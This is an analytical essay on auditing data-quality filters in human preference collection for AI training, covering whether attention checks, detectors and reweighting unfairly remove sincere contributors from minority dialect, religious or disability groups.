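Under the invariance baseline, an unbiased filter gives the same result to two contributions that express the same view and differ only in a marker of dialect, creed or disability. The auditor writes both versions, so the test doesn't require sincerity labels or population figures. It works only if the marker can be changed without changing the view.

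In *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), the auditor can either change the marker and hold everything else fixed, or also change whatever normally goes with it. The paper discusses a critique by the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who objects to the first method because a person's group shapes much of the rest of their life. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) reports a similar view, that it makes no sense to imagine two people who are identical except for race or gender. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that anyone who swaps a category must first say what that category is. The theory of race that best fits a simple swap treats race as a biological attribute, which the paper considers deeply problematic.

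These arguments mainly concern race and gender. Religion is a harder case, because a religion consists partly of beliefs. Our churchgoer might write, "As a Christian, I think it is wrong to console a mourner without mentioning God." An auditor could edit that sentence in several ways:

| Edit | Does the view survive? |
|---|---|
| Correct the grammar | Almost always |
| Add "I use a screen reader" | Yes, since it has no bearing on the judgement |
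| Change "Christian" to "Muslim" | Probably, though the two may expect different words of comfort |
| Change "Christian" to "atheist" | No, because hardly any atheist could mean it |
| Change "God" to "what gave his life meaning" | No, because it describes a different duty |

The atheist version is a strange sentence, so a filter that doubts it isn't necessarily biased against atheists. In other cases, a disability can be the basis for a judgement, as when a blind contributor objects from experience to a joke about blindness.

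An auditor can check the edits by asking people who hold the view whether each version still expresses it, and whether they would keep the judgement without the religious reason. If the churchgoer says the omission is wrong only because God asks to be remembered, her religion is part of the view, so no edit can remove it and keep the view. If she says the omission would be wrong anyway because the mourner is devout, an auditor can test a secular wording.

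Passing the minimal-edit test is weak evidence of fairness. A filter that rejected every religious reason would treat the Christian and Muslim versions identically. An AI-text detector could ignore all the markers in the table and still flag second-language writers for predictable prose. The auditor could instead ask Muslims with a similar conviction to write their own reasons, which is closer to Kohler-Hausmann's demand. But those reasons would also differ in length and vocabulary, so a gap might have nothing to do with creed. It is probably best to run both tests and treat a failure on the minimal edit as the clearer sign of bias.

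### Random removal as a control

Comparing a filter with random removal separates the effect of which data the filter removes from the effect of having less data, and it requires no theory of how groups differ. In tests by Fleisig and colleagues, agreement-based filters generally reduced the variety of answers to each question, while random removal did not, so the loss came from which people the filters removed.

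Random removal is a useful control, but it shouldn't be treated as the ideal, because even a perfect filter would produce different results. For example, removing people who always give the same answer should increase the variety of responses. In Mercer's poll, the respondents who said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 mostly unrelated questions favoured Trump by 30 points. Removing them shifts the result much further than random removal would, but the shift is justified. Random removal also preserves any recruitment bias, on average.

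### Whether some groups are less sincere

The choice between equal removal rates and equal wrongful removal rates depends largely on whether groups can differ in sincerity. They could differ in several ways.

Mercer suggests that people hunting for survey rewards claim to be young or Hispanic because researchers often look for such respondents. A question about Hispanic origin also usually has a yes-or-no answer, and bogus respondents tend to say "yes" to anything. Mercer warns against concluding that Hispanic people are poor respondents, since many of the suspect respondents were probably not Hispanic.

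Real members may differ as well. *More than just noise* gave 1,112 students an item that told them to choose "Neutral", and 126 chose something else. Failure rates varied by field of study, and the paper's figures imply that 9% of students in university communities failed, compared with 13% of the rest. Men and women did not differ significantly. But this was a single check, and the failures may reflect how students read the item.

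Fear of disclosure works differently, because it can make people profess a view they do not hold. Gervais and Najle (2017), in *How Many Atheists Are There?*, surveyed two samples of 2,000 US adults with a method that hides individual answers. Each person saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true of them. Adding a sensitive statement to some people's lists lets researchers estimate how many it applies to:

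share = average count with the statement − average count without it

Gervais and Najle's best estimate was that 26% of Americans are atheists, compared with 3% to 11% in telephone polls. According to the University of Kentucky, where both worked, one in three atheists in the online sample did not disclose their disbelief when asked directly.

The method has a serious weakness. *How many atheists are there in the U.S.?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019) reports that a control statement about whether 2 + 2 is less than 13 produced an estimate of 34% when it should have produced 0%. The true number of atheists is therefore very uncertain, though it is still plausible that many conceal their views.

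Hidden atheists would distort an audit's figures for other groups. If 26% of contributors were atheists and a third of them posed as believers or gave no hint of their atheism, the hidden ones would make up about a tenth of everyone not recorded as an atheist. Most filters would miss them, because a conventional religious answer does not look suspicious. The recorded atheists would be the open ones, who might well be more outspoken than those who hid their atheism.

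Politeness could have a similar effect. A contributor raised not to contradict a host may approve a reply she dislikes, and this may be more common in some cultures. Phillips and colleagues list the wish to give an acceptable answer among the causes of inaccurate responses, along with confusing questions, unsuitable reading levels and fatigue. Survey designers are responsible for several of these causes.

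An organised campaign can raise a group's share of insincere contributions if its members vote as instructed. But members of a congregation may give identical answers because they share a conviction. The two cases differ in whether people would have given the same answers without the instruction, which an auditor can't determine from the answers alone.

### Who has to prove the difference

A developer might defend a disparity by saying that one group is simply less sincere. An auditor can work out how large the difference would have to be. Let c be the share of insincere people a filter catches, w the share of sincere people it removes and i the insincere share of a group. If c and w are the same in both groups, their removal rates R differ by

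R_B − R_A = (c − w)(i_B − i_A)

The filter in version 1 of the opening table caught 60% of insincere people and removed 4% of A's sincere members. If the same rates applied to B, about 28% of B would have to be insincere, compared with 10% of A, to produce the 9.9-point gap in removals. A developer who offers this defence should have evidence for a difference of that size.

Yeom and Tschantz use a related idea, "disparity amplification", which occurs when the gap in outcomes exceeds the gap in the underlying trait. Version 1 amplifies because it has a 9.9-point gap between groups that are equally insincere. Version 2 does not, because B's removal rate is only 5.6 points higher while its insincerity is 10 points higher. But a terrible filter can also avoid amplification. Suppose A is 10% insincere and B is 20% insincere. The filter removes exactly the insincere members of A, but in B it keeps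 all the insincere members and removes a quarter of the sincere ones. The removal rates are then 10% and 20%, so the gap in removal equals the gap in insincerity. Yeom and Tschantz accept that avoiding amplification does not fully define fairness.

Phillips and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a new screening method. They object to making participants show that their answers are "within reason", particularly when the survey offered those answers as legitimate options. Their position seems right for preference data because the developer chooses the filter and holds the log, and contributors usually see neither.

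The burden should be possible to meet, because leaving fake respondents in the data harms the groups they claim to belong to. Before filtering, 13% of apparently Hispanic respondents in Mercer's poll said "yes" to at least ten of the 15 questions. After filtering with trap questions, no more than 2% of any demographic group did. That drop is partly automatic, since people failed the trap questions by saying "yes". The smaller first-answer effect is more independent evidence that the filter was removing careless answers. Neither result shows how many sincere Hispanic people the filter removed, and Mercer says there is no direct way to find out.

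An auditor could reasonably start by presuming that the real members of every group are equally sincere, without extending this to everyone who claims membership. Yeom and Tschantz use a parameter for how far the recorded labels are biased against a group, which allows the auditor to relax the presumption by degrees. The auditor could report the result for several values of the parameter so readers can see where the verdict changes.

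### Prejudice and credibility

The philosopher Miranda Fricker's (2007) account of testimonial injustice helps to separate an unlucky error from a wrong. A speaker suffers this injustice when a hearer, out of prejudice, gives them less credibility than the evidence warrants. Fricker's main example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury convicts despite clear evidence of his innocence. Milder prejudice can also cause this injustice. A hearer may find a speaker only slightly less credible because of an accent, but enough so that the speaker falls below the hearer's threshold for belief.

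Fricker argues that hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. She denies that credibility is a good to be shared out fairly, like money or health care. On this view, no group is owed a particular pass rate. That counts against equal removal rates as a test of justice and favours treating equally sincere people equally.

*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) treats the injustice as a measurable deficit, the amount by which a person's credibility falls short of their reliability. It argues that where attention is scarce, too much credibility for dominant users can create a deficit for marginalised ones. Both this position and Fricker's have a place in an audit. Fricker is right about the decision to keep or remove someone, because a filter can keep one contributor without removing another.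 But influence over the final data is limited. If 100 of 1,000 contributors hold a minority view and the filter lets in 250 bots that all repeat the majority view, the minority's share falls from 10% to 8%, even though the filter removed none of the 100.

Fricker also excludes mistakes, even careless ones, if no prejudice or other moral fault lies behind them. In one example, a philosopher dismisses a man's opinion about ethics because a sloppy web search suggested he was a medical doctor. Fricker calls this a stupid mistake, not a testimonial injustice. By the same reasoning, a developer who installs an untested AI-text detector may do no testimonial injustice to the second-language writers it removes. Perrine partly disagrees in *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice*, suggesting that someone can be harmed as a knower without any prejudice.

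The dispute affects what a developer owes the people it removed, such as an apology. The filter needs fixing either way, because the data misrepresent second-language writers. A developer who learns of the errors and keeps using the detector can no longer call the errors innocent mistakes.

*Testimonial injustice and prescriptive credibility deficits* (Munroe, 2020) extends the account of testimonial injustice to people who lose credibility because they defy a stereotype. A grader might accept a conservative Muslim's reasons and doubt those of a Muslim who supports same-sex marriage. The overall removal rate for Muslims could look normal even if the filter mostly removed data from those who defy the stereotype.

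### Persons, groups or views

That possibility raises the question of what an audit should protect. In the next example, two groups of 1,000 sincere contributors have exactly the same figures:

| In each group | Hold a minority view | Hold the majority view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Removed | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| Kept | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The filter removes 10% of each group, and everyone removed is sincere, so removal rates and wrongful removal rates are equal across groups. The group mix is unchanged, so if it matched the population before, it still does. The filter would also pass an invariance test if it ignores creed and dialect and reacts only to the opinion. Yet the minority view has fallen from 10% of contributors to 2%. Of the six baselines, only random removal reveals this drop, because it would leave about 180 of the 200 dissenters, give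 or take 8, while the filter leaves 36.

If influence belongs to people, each sincere contributor should count once, and a view's weight should depend on how many of them hold it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) applies a version of this principle to AI training, aiming for a model whose choices reflect the population's preferences proportionally. The filter in the table violates the principle because it discards dissenters at a far higher rate than other people.

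Dryzek and Niemeyer argue for representing discourses, by which they mean shared ways of understanding an issue, including its concepts, assumptions and metaphors. They think good decisions need criticism from every relevant standpoint, however few people hold it. For a similar reason, the Catholic Church used to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints. Dryzek and Niemeyer also doubt that a group, or even a person, has one voice. A government employee may prefer a party on moral grounds but vote against it to protect a job, and the vote records only one of those considerations.

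Their argument is about deliberation, where one good objection can change minds. So it is stronger for written reasons, which a developer can read, than for votes, which a reward model only counts. They do not claim that representing discourses is always better than representing people.

Giving views equal weight would also give more influence to each person who holds a less common view. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes that an AI's answers on disputed questions of value should win equal approval from each side, and acknowledges that this gives the smaller side more than its proportional share. It defends this on the grounds that symmetry is a long-established standard of fairness and that minorities often have less social power. If opinion were split 90 to 10, each member of the smaller side would have nine times the influence of a member of the larger side. Campaign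 organisers would then have a strong incentive to present a fringe opinion as a separate side.

Justified representation, an idea from voting theory, is a compromise. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a website that must choose k comments to highlight for n users. It requires that whenever at least n/k users all approve of the same comment, at least one of them approves of a highlighted comment. Shared approval defines the group, so nobody has to declare a religion or race.

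Revel and colleagues wanted to counter quality scores that suppress legitimate opinions, such as civility classifiers that disproportionately flag African American English. In their experiments with comments about campus protests, the rule gave more users a highlighted comment they approved of, without lowering other measures of quality. Their theory suggests that the rule reduces quality only slightly when opinions fall into a few clusters.

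The guarantee is weak because a whole group counts as satisfied if one member is. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) strengthens it by assigning each of n people to one of k statements, with about n/k people per statement. The assignment fails if any group of n/k people would all rate another statement above some level and their assigned statements below that level.

For an audit, it matters whether the developer applies such a rule before or after filtering. If the developer wants ten reasons to represent the 2,000 contributors in the example, a view needs 200 supporters to have a claim to representation, and the minority view has exactly 200. After filtering, the threshold falls to 180, but only 36 of the view's supporters remain, so the developer could leave it out and still satisfy the rule. Applying the rule before filtering would protect the dissenters, but it would also protect an opinion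 pasted in by 200 bots.

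## Ways to reduce a disparity and what they cost

If a filter removes sincere members of one group too often, the developer can redesign the checks, soften the consequences of failing them, or give more weight to the group's remaining members. Better checks are the most attractive remedy because they can spare sincere people without letting in more insincere ones. Much of the evidence again comes from surveys, and it rarely shows whether a remedy narrows the gap between groups.

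### Better checks

Morning Consult, a polling company, tried a check that told people to choose one item from a list, then to ignore that instruction and choose two particular items. More than half failed, but many of those who failed had picked one of the two items, so they had evidently read part of the text. The company advises testing checks on attentive people beforehand. A developer should include second-language readers and screen-reader users in these tests, since a check can confuse them even if it is clear to everyone else.

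Curran and Hauser (2019) had people talk through attention-check items such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". Some people gave valid reasons for answers that the designers would have counted as careless, far more often on some items than on others. A developer can therefore discard the items that most often drew such answers and keep the rest.

Other people understand a check and refuse to comply. Silber, Roßmann and Gummer (2022), in *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, estimate that 61% of those who failed their check did so deliberately. More people passed when the researchers gave them a clear reason for the check, and adding a sentence of explanation takes almost no effort.

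Translation costs more. In TISP, the 68-country survey, local researchers did most of the translating. Many teams had their versions translated back into English to find mistakes, but Mede and colleagues did not require independent back-translation, because of limits on time and budget. Since the meaning of "science" varies between languages, the questionnaire opened with a definition of the word, which followed English usage. A rating project could define "harm" in the same way, but the definition would impose one culture's meaning on everyone.

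Developers lose little by dropping maximum completion times, but minimum times do catch some clickers. *Accounting for careless and insufficient effort responding in large-scale survey data* (Ulitzsch, Shin and Lüdtke, 2023) applied three minimum times to a questionnaire answered by more than 400,000 school students for PISA, an international study of education. A customary cut-off of two seconds per item flagged 53% of responses to the questionnaire's sets of questions, and on three sets it flagged everybody. A one-second cut-off flagged 3%, and a cut-off at 30% of the average time in the student's own country and language group flagged 0.04%. A developer who copies a time limit from another project could easily remove half of the contributors or almost nobody.

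Shorter sessions may also help. By the same study's estimates, the share of careless responses rises from 3% on an early screen to 10% on a late one with similar questions. With shorter sessions, the developer would have to recruit more people to collect the same number of judgements.

Nobody seems to have measured whether accessible forms or fair pay reduce wrongful removals. The case for accessible forms is strong anyway, because a blind contributor who can't drag answers into order can't take part. Pay per task gives slow readers more reason to rush, because they earn less per hour. A $3 task pays $15 an hour to someone who needs 12 minutes and $7.50 to a screen-reader user who needs 24. Hourly pay removes that pressure but also rewards people who leave the page open and do something else.

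### Second chances

*Examining Emailed Feedback as Boosters After a College Drinking Intervention*, the plan for a trial among American students, describes a check that students can retry after a wrong answer. The software tells them that their answer was wrong, asks them to read carefully and lets them continue once they choose correctly, so one mistake doesn't exclude anyone. Someone who clicks without reading can also keep trying until an answer works, so the developer should record the number of attempts.

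Evidence is mixed on whether such messages improve later answers. When Blatte and Schaffner pointed out a contradiction to some respondents, 33% of them contradicted themselves again, compared with 35% of those who got no message. In an earlier experiment that they cite, three of four warnings at the start of a survey improved performance on its attention checks. A follow-up question can still help the developer find out what a contributor meant. If our churchgoer approves one secular condolence and rejects another, the developer can ask her why before treating the answers as inconsistent.

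The simplest way to give participants a second chance is to allow more failures. In *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, the researchers had planned to exclude anyone who failed even one of three checks, but they decided to allow one failure because they thought it was easy to slip in such a long study. This kept six more people in the sample.

In the earlier example of 20 attention tests, raising the limit from two failures to three has these effects:

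| Contributor | Chance of failing each test | Removed after two failures | Removed after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive native speaker | 2% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Attentive second-language reader | 4% | 19% | 4% |
| Skimmer | 10% | 61% | 32% |
| Random clicker | 50% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The change shrinks the gap in wrongful removal rates between the two attentive groups from 13 percentage points to less than four. Clickers still fail the filter, but about twice as many skimmers pass. The ratio of the two wrongful removal rates rises from about 3 to 6, so an auditor who looked only at ratios would think the change had increased the disparity.

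### Softer decisions after collection

Agreement scores do the least damage when developers use them to remove very few people, and Fleisig and colleagues put the limit at 5%. Developers can also discard only some of a person's answers. Many careless respondents start out attentive and tire later, according to *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (2023), which estimates when each person stopped paying attention. Developers can then keep the earlier answers and treat the later ones as missing. This would suit people whose concentration fades in a long session, including some with ADHD, but their views on the later questions would still be lost.

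Removing only people who fail several checks can protect sincere contributors whom a single check would wrongly flag. Faunalytics' *data quality assurance plan* advises using a comprehension check only alongside other checks, because people who read poorly may fail it. Suppose three checks each catch 60% of insincere contributors but wrongly flag 2% of sincere native speakers and 10% of sincere second-language writers. If the checks' errors are independent and the developer removes only people flagged at least twice, the filter catches 65% of the insincere contributors. It wrongly removes 0.1% of the sincere native speakers and 2.8% of the sincere second-language writers.

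That protection disappears if the checks wrongly flag the same people. Under the same Faunalytics plan, staff look for written answers with poor grammar or clunky phrasing, which people with weak English are also likely to produce. If limited English causes the same people to fail all three checks, the filter still removes 10% of second-language writers.

Down-weighting avoids an all-or-nothing decision. Ulitzsch and colleagues divided the times that students spent on each screen into overlapping bell curves, treated the fastest curve as careless answering, and weighted each student's answers by the probability that the student had been attentive. On most sets of questions, the averages for countries and language groups typically moved by only 0.01 standard deviations, but on the set with the most carelessness they moved by 0.17.

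The method can fail badly. On one set of questions, it classed 90% of the answers in Italy as careless because the times did not separate into a fast group and a slow one. *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding* (2026) warns more generally that a model can bias the results if it assumes the wrong form of carelessness. The method also gives less weight to sincere people who read quickly, though they still count for more than if the developer removed them.

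Human review is the most direct way to correct a wrongful removal. In the example of groups A and B, the filter removes 135 people. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each case could read them all in about 11 hours. Suppose reviewers restore 80% of the sincere people who were removed and 20% of the insincere. The wrongful removal rate falls from 4% to 0.8% in A and from 15% to 3% in B, and about 14 insincere people are also restored.

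The outcome is very different if people have to ask for a review. If 70% of A's wrongly removed members appeal but only 30% of B's do, perhaps because B's members write less English or expect to lose, the wrongful removal rates become 1.8% and 11.4%. The appeals help both groups, but sincere members of B are now more than six times as likely to be removed as sincere members of A, up from almost four times. Reviewing every removal, or every removal from the groups with the highest rates, is therefore better than waiting for complaints. Reviewers can still share the filter's biases, as the court cases suggest.

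### Different cut-offs for different groups

A developer could instead require stronger evidence before removing members of B. In the next table, we assume that suspicion scores in the example follow bell curves with equal spread, and that sincere members of B score higher than sincere members of A.

| Cut-off for B | Sincere B removed | Insincere B caught | All of B removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for A | 15% | 60% | 19.5% |
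| Set to equalise removal rates | 6% | 40% | 9.6% |
| Set to equalise wrongful removal rates | 4% | 32% | 6.8% |

For A the figures are 4%, 60% and 9.6%, and no cut-off for B matches all three. Equal wrongful removal rates also have a drawback for B itself, since insincere contributors rise from 5% to 7% of the people who remain in the group.

The American ban on group-specific cut-offs in job tests applies only to employers, and most raters are not employees. However, Section 1981, an older federal statute, bars intentional racial discrimination in contracts, and federal appeals courts have applied it to independent contractors. In the European Union, a permanent group-specific cut-off would need a group label for every new contributor. That fits poorly with Article 4a, which requires developers to delete these labels once they have corrected the bias. Disability law is more favourable to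 individual adjustments, such as extra time, and often requires employers to make them.

The moral objection to separate cut-offs is that two people with the same score get different treatment because of their religion or race. This is persuasive if a given score is equally strong evidence of insincerity in both groups. In the example, a high score is weaker evidence against members of B, because sincere members of B get high scores more often, so treating equal evidence equally would require different cut-offs. But a lenient cut-off for B also makes it easier for insincere people to pass by falsely claiming membership. If 100 fake accounts with scores distributed like those of B's insincere members claimed to belong to B, about 68 would pass under the most lenient rule, compared with 40 under the same cut-off for both groups.

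It is usually better to adjust for whatever raises the score. The 30% time limit in the PISA study varied with the student's country and language group, which makes some sense because the same question takes longer to read in some languages. A rating project could set time limits by the language raters read in or whether they use a screen reader, without asking about religion or race.

### Reweighting

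Reweighting gives more weight to each group's remaining members without changing the filter. In the example, 161 of B's 200 members remain, so each gets a weight of 200/161, or 1.24. Each of A's 904 remaining members gets a weight of 1,000/904, or 1.11. B then makes up 16.7% of the weighted data, as it did before filtering.

The group's views may not recover. Suppose 120 of the 200 thought a chatbot's reply was wrong, and the filter removed mostly people of that opinion:

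| Group B | Reply is wrong | Reply is acceptable | Share saying wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Removed | 33 | 6 | 85% |
| Kept | 87 | 74 | 54% |
| Kept, each counted 1.24 times | 108 | 92 | 54% |

Let *p* be the share who held the view before filtering, *k₁* the pass rate of those who held it and *k₀* that of everyone else. The share after filtering is

p′ = pk₁ / [pk₁ + (1 − p)k₀]

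Multiplying everyone's answers by 1.24 scales the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so the weight cancels out. If some but not all of the group held the view, *p′* equals *p* only when *k₁* equals *k₀*, meaning that removal was unrelated to the view.

Weighting people within smaller categories can help if removal depended on something the developer recorded. Suppose B has 100 people who read English well and 100 who read it poorly, and 50% of the good readers and 70% of the poor readers think the reply is wrong. The filter removes 4 good readers and 35 poor ones, regardless of their opinions. If everyone who remains gets the same weight, 58% of B appears to think the reply is wrong. Weighting the good readers by 100/96 and the poor readers by 100/65 restores the original 60%. But a narrow category may have very few people left after filtering. If only one member of a 20-person congregation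 remains, that person's answers get the weight of all 20.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested reweighting in a simulation. Their simulated population was split evenly between people more and less likely to find tweets offensive, but the more easily offended group made up a third of the annotator pool. Dividing each group's population share by its pool share gives weights of 1.5 and 0.75, or 2 to 1, so they included every judgement from the smaller group twice. A model trained on the adjusted data estimated the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on a representative pool. Its yes-or-no predictions hardly differed from those of the unadjusted models.

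The method did not help overall for hate speech, which was rarer, though it showed signs of helping on tweets that people disagreed about. The simulation also favoured reweighting, because Eckman and colleagues deleted the smaller group's judgements at random. A sincerity filter that removes particular opinions would be a harder test.

In TISP, Mede and colleagues used raking, which adjusts the weights to match one population figure after another until the sample fits them all. This reduced the weighted share of respondents with tertiary education from 59% to 28%. But raking needs a population figure for each category, and there was none for genders other than male and female, so respondents of other genders in effect got a weight of zero.

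Weights also magnify the influence of any insincere respondents who remain. In the 2020 wave of the election survey that Blatte and Schaffner studied, respondents who contradicted themselves twice had an average weight of 1.38, compared with 0.98 for those who never did.

### Training on a representative panel

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied reweighting to the training of a chatbot. Sortition is selection by lottery, which organisers of citizens' assemblies use to choose members. They started with 1,394 raters from the PRISM collection of rated conversations and set quotas to match US adults on seven traits, including religion, ethnicity and education. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 people. The lottery made the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, so that people in scarce categories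 would not almost certainly be left out.

They fine-tuned the same language model in four ways and compared the results with the untuned model:

| Version | Raters | Comparisons | How raters count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | Every comparison equally |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | By chance of selection |
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | Panel members equally |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | PRISM's own representative US subset |

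Sana and colleagues tested the models on 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped write in a separate public consultation. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers five times. At eight billion parameters, the Hard Panel model beat the Full PRISM model in 61.8% of comparisons and the US-Rep model in 57.6%. The Soft Panel model beat the Full PRISM model in 52.0%, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. The models ranked in the same order at one and three billion parameters.

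This is some evidence that the make-up of the rater pool affects a model's answers, but only a modest case for reweighting. Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel's training objective equals the Hard Panel's averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw. Both versions therefore have the same target demographic mix, so representation alone can't easily explain why one did so much better. The cause could be the particular 145 people drawn, or many training passes over a small dataset. Training the Hard Panel for less time didn't change the ranking, but none of the versions used a random panel of 145, which would have been the most useful comparison.

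Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, and no human judged the answers. The Hard Panel also discards about 90% of the raters, far more than most sincerity filters do. The study corrected for who had joined PRISM, so it doesn't show whether weighting can recover views that a filter removed.

### What an audit report should contain

A developer can publish the essential results of an audit in a short table. This one uses groups A and B, with an invented split between stages and an invented verdict:

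| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline, chosen before seeing the results | Equal wrongful removal rates, estimated with planted fakes and interviews |
| Contributors before filtering | 1,000 in A, 200 in B |
| Removed by attention checks | 50 in A, 15 in B |
| Removed by review of reasons | 46 in A, 24 in B |
| Total removal rate, with 95% range | A: 9.6% (7.9–11.6%); B: 19.5% (14.6–25.5%) |
| Share judging the reply wrong | 51% without the filter, 49% with it |

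Naming the baseline in advance stops a developer from later choosing one that makes its results look better, such as B's share of the population. Mede and colleagues publicly registered their methods before collecting data and later listed where they had departed from them. An auditor could do the same. Mede and colleagues also released their code and the raw, cleaned and weighted data, so other researchers can test the effect of different exclusion rules. Chalkidis found that Google's first Gemini paper contained only a general assurance that its data collection met the company's "best practices".

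Keeping unfiltered data puts raters' privacy at risk, especially when the data include written reasons. People whom a filter removed may also expect the developer to delete their answers. The developer can calculate the counts and the unfiltered verdict before deleting the text, but nobody could then test a different filter on it. Small counts can also identify people. If a project reports removing three of its four Zoroastrian raters, their colleagues may know who they are. Hiding counts below ten would protect these raters but would also hide the groups that most need an audit. Pooling counts from several projects, or showing the full table only to an outside auditor, would lose less information.

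A detailed report could also teach fakers how to pass. Kay (2025) describes careless respondents who already avoid detection by switching between "Agree" and "Strongly agree" instead of repeating one answer. The developer can publish the type of each check and its error rates without revealing the current questions and exact cut-offs. Rotating the questions would help, and the Psychonomic Society's *Out-thinking sub-optimal survey responders* describes an open database of more than 660 items. The developer would need to test each new item with the affected groups, which adds to the cost. Secrecy is also less effective than it used to be, since a contributor who gives the whole task to a chatbot will probably pass most attention checks without knowing what they are.
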